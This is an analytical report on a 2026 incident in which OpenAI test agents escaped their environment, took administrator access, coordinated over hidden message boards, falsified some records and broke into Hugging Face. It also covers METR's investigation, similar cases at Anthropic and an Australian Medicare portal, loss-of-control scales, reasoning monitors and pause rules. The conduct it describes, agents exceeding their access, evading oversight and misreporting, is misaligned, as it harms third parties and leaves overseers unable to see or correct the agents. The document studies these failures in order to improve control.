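OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives enough dates to compare what the agents did with what people did about it.

| Dates in 2026 | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchange messages and reach the internet during training | An OpenAI team sees some of this activity |
| 26–27 June | Gain administrator access to a service inside OpenAI | An alert leads staff to the test, and on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
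| 4–7 July | Overload the service until it fails | OpenAI takes the service offline, repairs it and resumes testing |
| 8–10 July | Set up a new message board and reach the internet again | OpenAI doesn't recognise what is happening |
| 11–13 July | Break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16–17 July | Have turned back to OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face announces the attack, and OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its data is affected |
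| 19–21 July | Gain administrator access to a group of OpenAI's research computers | An alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it tells Hugging Face and the public |
| 23–29 July | | OpenAI shuts down the models, finding one remaining version on the 29th |

The alert that led OpenAI to its agents came eight days after the first break-in and about eight weeks after late May, when a team first saw agents doing things they should not have been able to do. The people who dealt with the failed service in July did not understand the significance of the messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a company that both missed signs and failed to act on them.

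Hugging Face, which had neither set the task nor agreed to take part, stopped the attack six days before OpenAI's alert. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company had contained the intrusion and gone to the police without knowing who was responsible. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The attack had already slowed when Hugging Face stopped it, because a large share of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish.

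OpenAI helped stop the agents mostly by cleaning up what they had left behind. In the first hours of 20 July, its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 places where agents had left messages. This was necessary because an agent's effects can outlast its run. On 19 July, agents running on a different model had found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access, which ending the earlier agents' runs would not have prevented.

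The agents were hard to control because they worked fast, in large numbers and out of sight. OpenAI's account of its response doesn't mention any agent that tried to avoid being stopped.

### How far the investigation can be trusted

METR took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation, though it accepted about $400,000 in computing credits. It reports that OpenAI was forthcoming. But OpenAI set the dates and could remove non-public information from the report. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six closely resembled questions METR had already published. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. METR could not run the main model and did not assess the company's safeguards or its response.

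The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and far more text than they could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they call unreliable. The program that looked for false entries in the transcripts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. METR reports no sign that this biased the results, and it checked some of them, but it says the program missed cases.

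This investigation ran into the reviewing problem described in the previous sections. In six days with a thousand very long transcripts, investigators were able to establish the outline of what the agents had done, but only with the help of other agents and weeks after the events. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation would need the ability to run every model involved, complete records, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data for earlier cases of the same behaviour.

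### Other cases from 2026

AI agents also gained access to an Australian Medicare portal in June 2026, but people did not learn of it until August. With a delay that long, people cannot correct the agents during the run, and they have more difficulty establishing what happened because logs expire and staff forget.

Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests, which it said were misconfigured. People had again set the task and meant it to stay inside a test, but the test's boundary was wrong before the agents started work. An agent told to attack a practice target may be following its instructions quite closely when it attacks whatever it can reach. If so, the company lost control through its own mistake rather than through disobedience by the agents.

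The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs, so about 92% of runs had none. Whether that is a good record depends on how often someone uses the agent. If each run carried the same independent risk, a firm that gave an agent 30 such tasks would have about a 92% chance of at least one unsanctioned action. The rate might well differ in ordinary work, and the same doubt about external validity kept the grades low in the assessment by Uuk and colleagues.

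### Deviation, bounded loss and strict loss

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the testing organisation Apollo Research, offer a scale for such events. They reviewed 130 works on the future of AI and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, 12 of them concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. They distinguished three degrees of loss of control by severity (how many people an event harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

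A *deviation* causes limited harm and is easy to contain. A *bounded* loss of control causes great damage and is difficult or expensive, but still possible, to contain. A *strict* loss, such as human extinction, is permanent and affects all of humanity. Stix and colleagues set the line between deviation and bounded loss at about $1.4 billion in damage, based on a United States government threshold for when a cyberattack on data becomes a national event, adjusted for inflation. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded losses, four were strict, and none was a deviation.

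Every case described here is a deviation when judged by the amount of damage, and nothing in the record comes near a strict loss. Hugging Face lost control of some servers and private data, but it would be hard to value that damage at close to $1.4 billion.

The attack fits the other half of the definition less well, in which Stix and colleagues say that people can stop a deviation at little or no cost. OpenAI needed ten days from the alert to shut down the last of the models, and it says its response took substantial engineering effort and delayed its research at significant cost. The attack was therefore low in severity and moderately persistent. Stix and colleagues' graph cannot show this combination because they used the same estimate of economic damage for both measures, so every scenario scores equally on the two. A scale for control needs to measure severity and persistence separately,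 because an event that does little harm but takes weeks to end may be a better warning than an expensive accident that somebody stops in a minute.

Stix and colleagues don't count deviations as loss of control. They worry that a broad definition would lead to false alarms and make policymakers sceptical, and they point out that the European Union's Code of Practice covers risks large enough to affect the whole EU market. They acknowledge that some deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine".

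Engineers who work on the safety of aircraft and power stations define loss of control differently. In their method, which Barrett and colleagues apply to AI, a controller's job is to keep a system within its safety constraints. If the system moves outside them, the controller has lost control, whether or not anybody is hurt. By this definition, OpenAI lost control of its agents in May, when they first reached the internet, and again in July. Under the definition in the International AI Safety Report, OpenAI did not lose control either time, because it had a clear path to regaining control and took it.

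Barrett and colleagues' usage is closer to ordinary speech. A driver who skids across an empty road and stops on the grass has lost control of the car, even if nothing is damaged. The concern about false alarms is a reason to report how large a loss of control was, but it doesn't justify saying that people were in control of 700 agents whose activities they didn't know about.

### Misconfigured tests or a failure of control

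In its technical report, OpenAI calls the attack an "outlier scenario" that required an unusual combination of impossible tasks, agents that kept working for a very long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. The company also stresses that the protections in its public products were absent. In later tests, the software and standing instructions from those products made agents over a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI already used a program to check agents' reasoning for signs of trouble in many of its training runs, but not in these tests. OpenAI says the program's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

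If this is right, people had the means to control the agents but had not switched those controls on. That would be a much easier problem to solve than having agents that no known method can contain, and it is consistent with Kapoor and Narayanan's view that known methods would have prevented the attack.

Even after a hundredfold reduction, some agents could still compromise infrastructure when many are running. METR says the test launched tens of thousands of agents. If 5% of 20,000 agents would have compromised infrastructure without the protections, that is 1,000 agents, and about 10 still would with them. The message board in July began with a single agent asking for help. OpenAI also improved its monitoring program after learning what the agents had done, so its success on those records doesn't show how well it would detect something new. The program also depends on agents writing down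 what they are about to do. These agents did so quite openly, even while they were falsifying other records, and METR isn't sure why.

Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's own report and concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The head of Hugging Face said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part either. Both remarks are plausible and matter for deciding whom to blame, but they have little bearing on control, because a lack of malice doesn't explain why nobody had restrained the agent.

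The harsher reading is that noticing so late was itself the failure. Between 11 and 13 July OpenAI neither noticed the attack nor stopped it. On this reading, having a working monitor elsewhere in the company is no excuse, because it wasn't deployed where it was needed.

Both readings seem largely correct. OpenAI could probably have controlled these agents, and it didn't. The readings differ in what they imply about the next case, and the evidence on that is mixed. Misconfiguration explains a single accident well, but it is less reassuring as an explanation for several accidents at more than one company, because people will keep misconfiguring things and capable agents find the gaps faster than people do. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers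 doubt better security alone will prevent a repeat.

### What a pause proves

OpenAI locked away the model behind the attack and paused part of the training for its next planned releases. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August, and the company paused training again in September after further security failures. It also shelved the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic paused some of its work as well.

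These decisions are evidence of human control. They were expensive, no law required them, and competitors could have gained from them. Aguirre predicts that companies under competitive pressure will not accept that kind of delay, but two leading companies did for at least some weeks in 2026. Nothing suggests that any model obstructed the decisions.

The pauses show that people can control a programme of work between runs, or by ending runs they already know to be a problem. But people can pause work only after they notice something, so a pause can't show that they would notice in time during the next run. In July, control failed because people did not notice in time during a run.

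OpenAI had also paused testing briefly in July, taking the damaged service offline on the 5th, repairing it and resuming on the 7th. By the 8th the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet. Staff had the authority to stop the tests and used it, but they repaired the service without understanding that agents were using it to work together. The longer pause in August was better designed in this respect, because OpenAI used it to tighten security and run smaller tests of how its models behaved, though the second pause in September suggests that this was not enough.

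Shelving a release is limited evidence that a company controls a model. It protects people from whatever the model would have done in public use. But the main model in the July attack, which OpenAI never meant to release, reached Hugging Face from inside the company.

Better evidence would be how quickly people can stop a run that is going wrong. OpenAI has introduced a rule that, for the most severe alerts, staff on duty must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. During the attack the agents exchanged more than 500 messages an hour on average, or about 250 every 30 minutes, and the hesitant agent's "GO" came with a six-minute deadline. Half an hour is slow by comparison, but OpenAI believes an alert would have come a day before the July break-in, in which case it would have been fast enough.

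The new default may matter more than the time limit. On 27 June, staff received an alert, traced it to the right test, and decided the test did not need to stop. Under the new rule, staff who are unsure must stop the run first and investigate afterwards. OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to shut down a run automatically, which would remove the half-hour window but make people dependent on the quality of the alerts.

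Without waiting for another accident, a company could have an agent break a rule harmlessly at a time unknown to the staff on duty, and record how long they took to notice the violation, understand it and stop the agent. Anthropic did something similar when it inserted dangerous commands into its testers' sessions, and most of the testers approved them. Repeating such drills as models improve, and publishing even the bad results, would provide better evidence of control during a run than repeated pauses after runs.
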